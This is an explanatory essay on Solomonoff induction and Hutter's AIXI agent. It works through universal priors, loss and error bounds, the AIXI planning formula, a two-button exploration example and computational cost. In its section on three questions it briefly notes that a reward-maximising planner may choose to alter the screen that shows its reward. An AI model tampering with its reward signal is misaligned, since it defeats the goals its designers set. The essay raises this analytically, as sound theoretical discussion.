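# Whether a simplicity prior with Bayesian updating gives a world model that can be used for planning

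## The proposal and the terms it uses

A simplicity prior assigns higher starting probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Combined with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, it gives a general method for learning from experience. The learner starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, favours the shorter ones, and updates their probabilities as data come in. Some researchers think this method also supplies, at least in principle, most of what an agent needs to act well. An agent that can predict its own future experience can predict the result of each available action and choose the action with the best predicted result.

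The second step needs a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to predict the consequences of its possible actions. The proposal is that the learned predictor can be that model. It has attracted mathematicians because they can write down both steps exactly, which is rare for theories of intelligence, and can therefore say fairly exactly where the steps might fail.

### Programs as hypotheses

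The input is a record of sense data. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction in dialogue form, uses the example of a robot with a webcam. Each frame has 1920 by 1080 pixels with 32 bits of colour per pixel, which makes a number about 66 million bits long, and the robot receives sixty frames a second. Its past observations form one long string of bits, and prediction means assigning probabilities to the next bits. Questions about the world have to be restated as questions about future frames. For example, "Will Canada invade the United States?" becomes "Given everything seen so far, how probable are future frames that show a news headline reporting an invasion?"

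A hypothesis here is a program that reads the string so far and gives a probability for the next bit. For example, "alternate 0 and 1" predicts each bit with certainty, while "fair coin" always gives a probability of one half. A program can also adjust its predictions based on the bits it has read. Laplace's rule of succession, which fits in one line of code, gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next bit is a 1 after M ones and N zeros. The list of hypotheses contains every program, so nobody has to think of the right one beforehand.

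Comparing programs by length requires a fixed language to write them in. A universal machine provides that language. It is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, once it has a description of that other computer. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. Program length is the number of bits in the program written for that machine, and the universal prior gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L. For example, a five-bit program is one of 32 possible five-bit strings and gets the weight 1/32.

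This rule fails if every string counts as a program, because the strings of each length have a total weight of 1 and there are infinitely many lengths. The usual fix, which Arbital also gives, is to allow only sets of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. The weights of such a set never add up to more than 1. For example, if the valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to exactly 1, so no fifth program can be added.

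The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the fixed machine. A million alternating bits have a very low complexity because a short loop can print them all. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a million, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one sequence in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Size alone does not make an object complex. Arbital gives the example of a library of all possible books, which a tiny program can print, whereas a program that prints one particular book has to contain the information in that book. For the same reason, a theory that posits a vast number of stars can be simple if its laws are short.

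Program lengths depend on the machine. An object's complexity can differ between two universal machines, but by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, and that length is the same for every object.

### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and there are only three hypotheses: "alternate for ever" (starting with 0), which takes 5 bits to write; "fair coin", which takes 3; and "alternate for six bits, then all ones", which takes 12. The prior is a hypothesis's weight before the data, and the posterior is its probability after them. To calculate the posteriors, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

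| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 010101 | Product | Posterior | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate for ever (5 bits) | 1/32 | 1 | 128/4096 | 0.934 | 1 |
| Fair coin (3 bits) | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8/4096 | 0.058 | 1/2 |
| Alternate for six bits, then all ones (12 bits) | 1/4096 | 1 | 1/4096 | 0.007 | 0 |

The products add up to 137/4096, so the posterior of "alternate for ever" is 128/137, and the other posteriors are calculated the same way. The prediction comes from the mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. Here the probability of a 0 is 0.934 × 1 + 0.058 × 1/2 + 0.007 × 0, or about 0.96.

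Before any data, the coin hypothesis has four times the weight of alternation. Each bit that fits the alternating pattern halves the coin's weight relative to alternation, so the two are level after two bits, and alternation leads by sixteen to one after six. The 12-bit hypothesis fits those six bits, 010101, exactly as well as "alternate for ever" does. Alternation has more weight only because the 12-bit hypothesis needs seven extra bits of program, which the simplicity prior penalises by a factor of 2^7 = 128. The seventh bit of data will rule out one of the two. If it is a 0, the 12-bit hypothesis is ruled out and alternation rises to 0.97. If it is a 1, alternation is ruled out, leaving the coin with 0.8 and the 12-bit hypothesis with 0.2.

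The three lengths are invented, and the answer depends on them. On a badly chosen machine, "alternate for ever" might be 15 bits long while the other two programs keep their lengths. Its posterior after 010101 would then be 0.014, against 0.88 for the coin. Ten more alternating bits would raise it to 0.94. A bad choice of machine therefore increases the amount of data needed, and a worse choice increases it further.

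Solomonoff induction does this same calculation over every program for the universal machine. No computer can complete it, but it is mathematically well defined, and there are provable bounds on its total prediction error.

### From predicting to acting

If an agent only had to bet on the seventh bit, the figure of 0.96 would be enough. It should bet on 0, and its bet does not change the bit. Marcus Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls such problems passive because the agent's outputs do not influence the environment, and good induction is sufficient to solve them. He calls games and optimisation problems active, and holds that they cannot be reduced to induction. In chess, for example, what a player sees next depends on the move they just made.

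So the framework has to include actions. The agent and environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is an observation and, in some settings, a reward. In chess, the percept might be the position after the opponent's reply, together with a reward of 1 if the agent has just won and 0 otherwise. (Hutter calls the reward "credit".) In the technical sense, an environment is a hypothesis that takes the agent's actions as input and gives probabilities for the agent's percepts. An example is "the rules of chess, with an opponent who always captures when possible". Unlike the programs in the previous example, which mapped past bits to the next bit, environments map past bits and actions to the next percept.

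A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. "Open with the king's pawn; if the opponent does the same, bring out a knight" is the start of a chess policy, but a complete one would also cover games that never get played. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead the agent counts its rewards. In Hutter's chess example, reward comes only at the end of a game, so an agent with a horizon of one move has no reason to prefer one opening to another and plays very badly. An agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game will play to win.

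If the agent already knew the true environment, it could choose a policy with a standard procedure called expectimax. At each future step, it would average over the percepts that might follow each action and take the maximum over the actions, working back from the horizon to the present move. Hutter says of this part of his theory that there is "nothing remarkable or new here". His new idea was to replace the known environment with a mixture of all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The resulting agent is now called AIXI. It learns and plans with a single formula, and the mixture is its world model.

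### Where the proposal came from

Ray Solomonoff had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses in Chicago and wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, John McCarthy said at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that every mathematical problem could be restated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that continuing a sequence was not a problem of that kind. He set out his own theory in a 1960 report and two long papers in 1964. The abstract of the first paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, describes four models of induction, one of which has prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff acknowledges there that "few rigorous results are presented". For instance,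 he had encountered the problem of infinite total weight described above, and in 1960 had dealt with it by adding an arbitrary damping factor. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity, which came to be named after Kolmogorov. According to Gács and Vitányi, few people seem to have noticed Solomonoff's publications until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968.

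Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the universal prior rigorous around 1970. In his version, a universal machine reads an endless series of fair coin tosses, and the universal prior of a string is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. A particular five-bit program turns up with probability 1/32, so the weight 2^-L for a program of L bits follows from the coin tosses and doesn't have to be assumed separately. Levin also showed that this prior is dominant, meaning that for each hypothesis, it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Most later theorems about prediction rely on dominance. None of this work specified how an agent should act, and Hutter's 2000 paper combined it with decision theory.

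### Three questions

The proposal includes a claim about prediction and a claim about choice, which are easy to confuse. An intermediate claim concerns actions that the agent has not taken. Some of these three claims can be true while others are false.

One question is whether the method predicts what happens well, given the actions the agent actually takes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that it does by proving that a version of Solomonoff induction is optimal, in the sense that another predictor can beat it only by as much as the information about the data built into that predictor in advance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts this and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

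Another question is whether the method predicts well what untried actions would do. An agent with two buttons might have pressed the left one ten thousand times, predicting the result correctly each time, and never pressed the right one. To plan, it has to compare the two, but its data are evidence about the right button only to the extent that the hypotheses still consistent with the data connect it to the left. Hutter extended the convergence of the universal mixture to environments that respond to actions, and considered this a strong argument for his agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), however, points out that under some universal priors the agent expects zero reward forever if it leaves a fixed policy, and may never come to act optimally.

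The last question is whether search over the predictions chooses actions that bring about the intended outcomes. Even correct predictions about both buttons would not guarantee that. If the reward is a number on a screen, the plan with the highest predicted reward may be to alter the screen. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the most confident positive answer, claiming that AIXI could learn any learnable task and probably do so better than any other unbiased agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. Hutter's 2000 paper had already conceded "certain difficulties" in proving that the agent is optimal, and even in saying in what sense it is optimal.

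## The case that simplicity-weighted learning predicts well

The firmest results in favour of the proposal concern only prediction. If some computer program could have generated the data, Solomonoff induction's total error in predicting them is bounded, even if the data never end, and the bound is proportional to the length of that program. The proof is a few lines long, assumes nothing about what kind of pattern the data contain, and requires of the prior only that it give every hypothesis some weight.

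### Two definitions of the universal prior

Levin's version of the universal prior, in which the machine reads its coin tosses from a tape, gives a string x the probability:

M(x) = Σ 2^-length(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

A program here ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes writing x. Tapes that differ only after that point all begin with the same program, so its weight already covers them. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that such weights add up to at most 1. Each program corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. For a program of L bits, these numbers fill an interval of length 2^-L, which is the program's weight. Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other. That never happens, so the lengths of the intervals add up to at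 most 1.

A toy machine, though far from universal, illustrates the sum. If the first bit on its tape is 0, it copies the rest of the tape to its output. If the tape begins with 10, it prints 01 repeatedly forever, and if it begins with 11, it prints nothing. Two programs give an output that begins with 01: 001, with weight 1/8, and 10, with weight 1/4. So M(01) is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.

The other definition starts from hypotheses and takes their mixture:

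ξ(x) = Σ w(i) · Pᵢ(x), summed over all hypotheses i

Here Pᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the string x, and w(i) is the prior weight of that hypothesis. The toy machine gives the hypothesis "fair coin" weight 1/2, because half of all tapes begin with 0, and the hypothesis "alternate" weight 1/4. Their mixture gives 01 a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1, which is 3/8 again.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the sum over programs can always be rewritten as a mixture of hypotheses. Every program that produces output on their universal machine consists of a code for some other machine, followed by an input for that machine. The program's weight is therefore the weight of the code times the weight of the input. Grouping the programs by code gives a mixture in which each hypothesis has the weight of its code. The mixture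 still includes probabilistic hypotheses, because a deterministic machine fed random input behaves like one, as the copying rule does in the toy example. Conversely, every universal mixture equals the sum over programs for some universal machine.

Hutter usually gives hypothesis i the weight 2^-K(i), where K(i) is its Kolmogorov complexity. With these weights, the two definitions agree only up to a constant factor. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains why they agree this closely. M is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so the mixture is at least M times M's weight. The mixture is also one of the hypotheses that M averages, so M is at least a fixed fraction of the mixture. This argument needs a class of hypotheses that contains its own average, but the class of computable probability distributions does not. Levin therefore widened the class to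 include everything that a computer can approximate from below. Some members of the wider class have probabilities that add up to less than 1, because a machine may stop printing.

If all strings of a given length were equally likely, the next bit would be 0 with probability 1/2, whatever came before it. But when the toy machine runs a random program, the next bit after 01 is 0 with probability 5/6.

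### Dominance limits the total loss

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it cannot be smaller than any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) · Pᵢ(x), for every hypothesis i and every string x

This is dominance. For the universal prior, Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the fraction as 2^-K(i).

To get from dominance to a limit on error, we need a way to score predictions. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that then occurred has a log loss of log₂(1/p) bits. That is 0 for a prediction made with certainty, 1 for a probability of one half, and about 6.6 for a probability of 1%. The losses on successive bits add up, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities inside them. The product of the probabilities given to successive bits is the probability given to the whole string. So the total log loss of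 hypothesis i on the string x is -log₂ Pᵢ(x), and that of the mixture is at most -log₂ ξ(x). Subtracting one from the other and applying dominance gives:

excess loss of the mixture over hypothesis i ≤ log₂ (Pᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ -log₂ w(i)

Sterkenburg gives this proof for mixtures in general and points out that it holds on every sequence, so it requires no assumption about where the data came from. Changing the prior by a constant factor adds only a constant number of bits to the limit.

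The string 010101 and its three hypotheses can serve as a check. Their weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 512/641 for "fair coin", 128/641 for "alternate for ever" and 1/641 for "alternate for six bits, then all ones". The mixture predicts the six bits as follows.

| | 1st bit (0) | 2nd bit (1) | 3rd bit (0) | 4th bit (1) | 5th bit (0) | 6th bit (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the mixture gave it | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
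| Log loss in bits | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The mixture's total loss is about 2.2 bits. "Alternate for ever" has a loss of zero, and the theorem limits the mixture's excess over it to log₂(641/128), or about 2.3 bits. If the alternation continues for ever, the mixture's total approaches that limit without exceeding it. The fair coin had most of the weight at the start, but its loss is already 6 bits, well above the mixture's.

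Suppose the true source has a 1,000-bit program. Its prior weight is at least 2^-1000, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^-1000 is -1,000, so the total excess loss is at most 1,000 bits. Over a million predictions, this averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction. At that rate, the mixture assigned the bits that occurred at least about 99.93% of the probability that the true source assigned them, taking the geometric mean. Over the first thousand predictions, the same limit allows an excess of one bit per prediction. Guessing by coin toss also meets that limit, so the guarantee is informative only once the data are longer than the program.

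For a robot with a webcam, the program has to generate the robot's own observations. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* notes that it must therefore include the robot's place in time and space as well as the laws of its universe. That could take far more than 1,000 bits, but a single uncompressed frame has 66 million, so the data soon contain more bits than even a very long program.

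The limit is also useful when no program describes the source. A coin might have a bias that no computer can calculate. Laplace's rule is computable and predicts such a coin well, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of a short program. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses this argument to show that the universal prior does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant, even in environments that are not computable.

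### Convergence and the number of mistakes

Low log loss relative to the true source implies that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Suppose a computable source with complexity K generates the data. At each step, the mixture's expected excess loss over the source is zero or more, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. These expected losses add up to at most K bits, or K × ln 2 in the natural units that Hutter uses, plus a constant that depends on the machine. A standard inequality then says that the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit is at most half the expected excess loss in natural units. The expected total squared error is therefore at most:

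½ × ln 2 × K, or about 0.35 K, plus a constant

Solomonoff proved this bound in 1978. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant here and below. The terms of an infinite series with a finite sum shrink to zero, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. The bound also limits the number of large errors. Each error of more than 0.1 in a probability adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is below 34,700, no matter how much data there is.

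Many decisions need a definite guess, so the number of mistakes matters. If the source is a fixed computable sequence, like the binary digits of pi, the log loss limits that number. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit is wrong only when it gave the right bit a probability of at most one half, and each mistake adds at least one bit to the total log loss. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the total is at most 1,000 bits, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

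With a noisy source, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this predictor informed and compares the universal one with it. If both guess the more probable bit, and the informed predictor expects to make E mistakes, then the universal predictor's expected number of additional mistakes is less than:

H + √(4EH + H²), where H is at most ln 2 × K plus a constant

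Suppose again that K = 1,000, but the source is so noisy that the informed predictor is wrong a third of the time. Over a million predictions, it makes about 333,000 mistakes, and the universal predictor makes at most about 31,000 more, or 3.1 per hundred predictions. Over a billion predictions, the excess is at most 0.1 per hundred.

Hutter illustrates this with a betting game. A dealer has one die with four black faces and two white, and another with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. A player pays $3 per round to guess the colour and receives $5 if the guess is right. A player who knows the rule and always guesses the likelier colour is wrong a third of the time and gains 33 cents a round on average. One who knows the rule but guesses each colour with the probability that it comes up is wrong four times in nine and loses 22 cents a round on average, so a player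 can know the exact probabilities and still lose money by using them badly. The universal predictor has to learn the rule from the throws. If it always guesses the colour it considers likelier, then by Hutter's bound it is in profit after about 229 rounds for each bit of the rule's complexity, or a few thousand rounds for a simple rule.

Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the results from bits and guesses to any finite alphabet and any way of scoring each decision with a loss between 0 and 1. Hutter shows that the square root of the universal predictor's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's by at most √(2 × ln 2 × K), which is about 37 when K is 1,000. In all these cases, as in the dice game, the decisions have no effect on what comes next.

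### How far the prior has to favour simplicity

No prior can give infinitely many hypotheses the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more, so every program longer than the longest of these has a smaller weight. The same argument works for any threshold above zero. Every prior over all programs therefore favours simplicity in the weak sense that the weights fall towards zero as programs get longer.

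The weak sense still allows a prior to favour a very complex program. A prior could give half the total weight to one program of a million bits and halve the weights of all the others, and the bound for every other hypothesis would rise by just one bit. Hutter also argues for the specific weights 2^-K, on the grounds that another prior can improve on their bounds by no more than about the length of the program that computes that prior. The prior in the example does much better if its favoured program is true, but any program that computes this prior has to contain the favoured one, so it is also about a million bits long. A counting argument also shows that, for most sources of complexity K, no predictor can avoid making a number of errors proportional to K. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the method predicts well, since the proof of convergence uses only dominance, and program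 lengths depend on the machine.

The weights also deal with theories made to fit the data after the fact. A program that stores the observations gets them all right, but it is about as long as their shortest description, so its weight is tiny. Hutter applies this to the old puzzle of whether a known fact can support a theory that someone thinks of later, as the known motion of Mercury supported general relativity. In his framework, the theory had its weight from the start, so it makes no difference when someone thought of it.

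Giving exact laws a positive prior weight matters for long forecasts. Suppose an ornithologist has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and uses Laplace's rule, which starts by treating all possible proportions of black ravens as equally likely. The probability that the next raven is black is 0.999, but the probability that the next million are all black is only about 0.001. The law "all ravens are black" is a single point among infinitely many proportions, so its prior is zero and no number of black ravens can raise it. If the law starts with half the weight instead, the probability that the next million are all black is 0.999. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable proportion, including exactly 1, and Hutter notes that its forecasts also converge many steps ahead. A planner needs such forecasts because a plan may depend on a regularity holding for a long time.

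### When the errors fall

All these limits apply to sums. Hutter says that, after a given number of observations, they "give no guarantee on the next instance". This is a serious gap for a planner because a single prediction can decide whether a plan succeeds.

The small example shows how much of the loss can fall on a single prediction. If the truth is "alternate for six bits, then all ones", the mixture's total excess loss is at most log₂ 641, or 9.3 bits. It loses 2.2 bits on the first six predictions, which get steadily better. It then gives the seventh bit a probability of 0.036 and loses 4.8 bits, about half of the maximum. An agent that had staked everything on its prediction of the seventh bit would have been ruined, even though every theorem held. For the 1,000-bit source, the bound permits 150 predictions that give 1% to something that was certain to happen. Among a million predictions,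 these would barely affect the average, but they could include all the ones that the agent's plans depended on, and some hypotheses even err at chosen moments.

Hutter looked for limits on the error of single predictions and found only weak ones. After n ones in a row, the universal prior gives a 0 a probability of about 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n, this is no more than about 1/n, much as with Laplace's rule, but it jumps when n is a large number with a very short description. If the ones stand for sunrises, the predictor assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day about as far off. Hutter admits this looks odd but does not find it absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. The jumps cannot be too large or too frequent, because their sum is finite.

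He also has a better bound on future errors. After n observations, their expected total is at most about ln 2 times the sum of K(n) and the complexity of the source given those observations. Suppose the source repeats one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The original bound permits up to a million errors. After one viewing, the data contain the picture, so the new bound permits only a handful more. But the agent does not know the true source and cannot compute Kolmogorov complexity, so it cannot use this bound to tell whether serious errors are still to come.

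The theorems also apply only to predictions of the data the agent receives. In the two-button example, if two hypotheses make the same predictions about the left button but different ones about the right, ten thousand presses of the left button leave the ratio of their prior weights unchanged.

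## The case that the predictor can be used to plan

An agent that has only pressed the left button needs a prediction for the right button before it can compare the two. A mixture of environments always gives such a prediction, because each environment assigns probabilities to the results of every action and the mixture averages them. Hutter's agent AIXI plans with these averages. The main argument for AIXI is that no policy has a higher expected reward when the environments are weighted by AIXI's own prior.

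### Environments that respond to actions

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lets a percept depend on everything that has happened so far, including the latest action, but not on actions the agent has yet to take. An environment ν gives a probability to each series of percepts, given a series of actions:

ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here a₁ and e₁ are the action and the percept of the first step, and m is the last step that the agent counts. The universal mixture averages these probabilities, as it did for hypotheses without actions:

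ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ), summed over all environments ν

The weights w(ν) come from the universal prior, and Bayes' rule updates them after each percept. The agent's actions don't change the weights, because environments take actions as inputs and don't predict them. The convergence proof for prediction carries over for the same reason, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the actions "pure spectators". Whatever actions the agent takes, its forecasts of the percepts that follow them converge to the true probabilities.

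The value of a policy π in an environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the total reward that the policy earns there on average over the m steps. Its value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Suppose a chess policy wins 60% of its games against one kind of opponent and 20% against another. If the mixture gives both kinds equal weight, the policy's value in the mixture is 0.4 wins per game. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture.

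### The planning formula

In principle, the agent could list all policies, work out the value of each and take the best. Hutter shows that a step-by-step calculation leads to the same actions. At step k, after the history h, AIXI takes the action:

argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [(rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | All actions and percepts before step k |
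| rₖ | The reward contained in the percept eₖ |
| ξ(eₖ…eₘ \| h, aₖ…aₘ) | The mixture's probability for these future percepts, given the history and these future actions |
| Σ(eₖ) | Add up the results for every percept that might come at step k |
| max(aₖ₊₁) | Take the result of the best action at step k + 1 |
| argmax(aₖ) | Name the action with the best result |

This is expectimax with the universal mixture in place of a known environment. The calculation runs from right to left, starting with complete futures, each with a total reward and a probability.

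The choice of aₖ₊₁ comes after the sum over eₖ, so the agent makes that choice separately for every percept it might have seen by then. The result is a conditional plan, such as "press B, and press it again only if the first press brings a reward". If all the choices came before all the sums, the formula would give a fixed list of actions, and the agent would see no benefit in learning along the way.

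### Two buttons

A mixture of two environments is enough to show the effect. In E1, which has weight 0.8, button A gives a reward of 0.5 per step and button B gives none. In E2, which has weight 0.2, A also gives 0.5 but B gives 1. The agent has only pressed A so far, so its observations don't distinguish the two environments.

Suppose five steps remain. If the agent presses B, it receives 1 with probability 0.2. This rules out E1, so B is the best button for the other four steps, and the total is 5. With probability 0.8 it receives nothing, which rules out E2, and four presses of A bring the total to 2. The average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Pressing A throughout gives 2.5, so the agent presses B.

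Over m steps, pressing A every time is worth 0.5m. Trying B once and then sticking with the better button is worth 0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2m, which is 0.6m − 0.4.

| Steps counted (m) | Always A | Try B once, then choose | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 59.6 | 20 |

The agent therefore experiments whenever m is greater than 4. It does so at once, because each step of delay lowers its total by 0.1 on average. An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would average 0.6m, only 0.4 more than this agent, however large m is.

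Many learning algorithms add a bonus to the reward for trying something new. AIXI doesn't need one, and Genewein and colleagues point out that this makes its curiosity selective, since AIXI values an experiment only if the result could lead to more reward later. If a third button gave no reward and displayed a new random pattern each time, a novelty bonus could keep an agent pressing it forever. AIXI would stop pressing it once it assigned a very low probability to the patterns being useful.

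How readily the agent experiments depends on its prior. If E2 has weight p and E1 has the rest, trying B is worthwhile when m is greater than (1 − p)/p. Under the universal prior, if E2's program were 20 bits longer than E1's, its weight would be 2^20 times smaller, and the agent would try B only if it counted more than about a million steps. Each further bit would double that number. Under some universal priors, AIXI never experiments. The agent also needs a horizon. Genewein and colleagues note that for tasks without a fixed end, no single way of weighing near rewards against distant ones is correct, so the designer has to choose one.

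### What "optimal" means here

AIXI's optimality follows from its definition. It is the policy with the highest value in the mixture, and a policy's value in the mixture is its average value across all environments, weighted by the prior. No policy has a higher average under that prior, but another policy can earn more in a particular environment. If E1 is the true environment, an agent that always presses A earns 0.5m and the experimenting agent earns 0.5 less.

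Hutter also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which is impossible. This property is weak, since "always press A" also has it in the two-button example. Any policy that earns as much as "always press A" in E1 can never press B there. The two environments look the same until the policy presses B, so it never presses B in E2 either.

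A stronger guarantee would resemble the one for prediction, where the complexity of the true source limits the total error. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that nothing similar can hold for action. In one of its two example environments, choosing left on the first step gives a reward of 1 at every step, and choosing right gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Both environments have very short programs, yet over a million steps, any policy that doesn't randomize its first action gets nothing in one of them, where the other first action would have earned a million. An agent may be unable to undo the effects of a mistake, whereas a predictor can recover because it keeps receiving data.

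Hutter therefore looked for conditional guarantees. If any policy learns to act optimally in every environment of a class, then so does the agent that plans with the mixture over that class. Hutter calls such policies self-optimizing. They exist for repeated games, prediction problems and environments in which the agent can always return to where it was, though results of this kind depend on how the agent values the future. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) caution in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that there may be no widely recognised class that allows self-optimizing policies when the value of rewards shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is the most common assumption.

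Another defence is to accept that optimality is relative to a prior. Suppose a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The standard Bayesian solution treats all odds as equally likely at first and then maximises expected winnings, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes that many people simply call the result optimal. On this view AIXI is optimal by construction, and the self-optimizing theorems only measure how much worse an agent does when it doesn't know its environment. The comparison only partly holds, because the gambler keeps getting chances to try each machine, so a poor prior usually does limited harm, whereas in the left-or-right example the choice depends entirely on the prior. Hutter wrote in his 2000 paper that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011)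 he conceded that the results for AIXI, unlike those for induction, were still not strong enough to remove all doubts.

### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a definition of intelligence in 2007. The Legg-Hutter measure of a policy π is:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

This score is the policy's value in the universal mixture. To score high, a policy must do well across a very wide range of tasks, and simpler tasks count for more. If the two-button environments were the only ones, "always B" would score 2 over ten steps, "always A" 5, and the experimenting policy 5.6.

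AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so its score is not separate evidence in its favour. The case for AIXI depends on whether the average used to score it is a good measure of intelligence. Hutter ranked agents by the same average in his first papers, and remarked that proving the ranking reliable would also prove AIXI universally optimal. He believed the ranking was reliable but offered no proof.

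Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with another learning algorithm, or with a trained system after AIXI has received the same training data. A more specialised algorithm may still beat it on any particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks. They also acknowledge the criticism that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Dropping the other worlds would require strong assumptions about which ones matter.

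### What exact search costs

The planning formula covers every combination of future actions and percepts. With two actions and two possible percepts, each step multiplies the number of branches by four. Over 20 steps there are 4^20 branches, or about 10^12. A computer that handled a billion branches a second would need about 18 minutes. For 30 steps it would need about 36 years, and for 40 steps about 38 million years. Hutter has in mind agents that see through a video camera, whose actions and percepts take up some 65,000 bits per step, so a single step has about 2^65,000 branches. Each branch also needs a probability from the universal mixture, which no computer can calculate exactly.

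Hutter dealt with the uncomputability, at least formally, by constructing a bounded agent called AIXItl. It considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most time t per step. He proves that it is superior, in a sense he defines, to every other agent within the same limits. AIXItl itself takes on the order of t × 2^l time per step. If l is 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 times the limit for each agent it outperforms. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXItl as still intractable.

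A planner can avoid some of this computation. Monte Carlo AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, samples only a small share of the branches. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computing power to brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, including in chess. Search has instead succeeded by using learned estimates of how good a position is and looking only at promising moves.

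### Learning to predict one's own choices

AIXI also wastes most of its work. After each percept, it plans again from the beginning and keeps only the action from the last search. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero do better by training a network to predict the moves their search chooses, so that later searches start from good guesses. Catt and colleagues asked whether an ideal agent, which they call Self-AIXI, could go further and replace nearly all of its planning with learning.

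Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture over environments and a second mixture, over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions from its past ones. It updates both by Bayes' rule. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-AIXI maximises only over the present action, whereas AIXI also maximises over the action at every future step.

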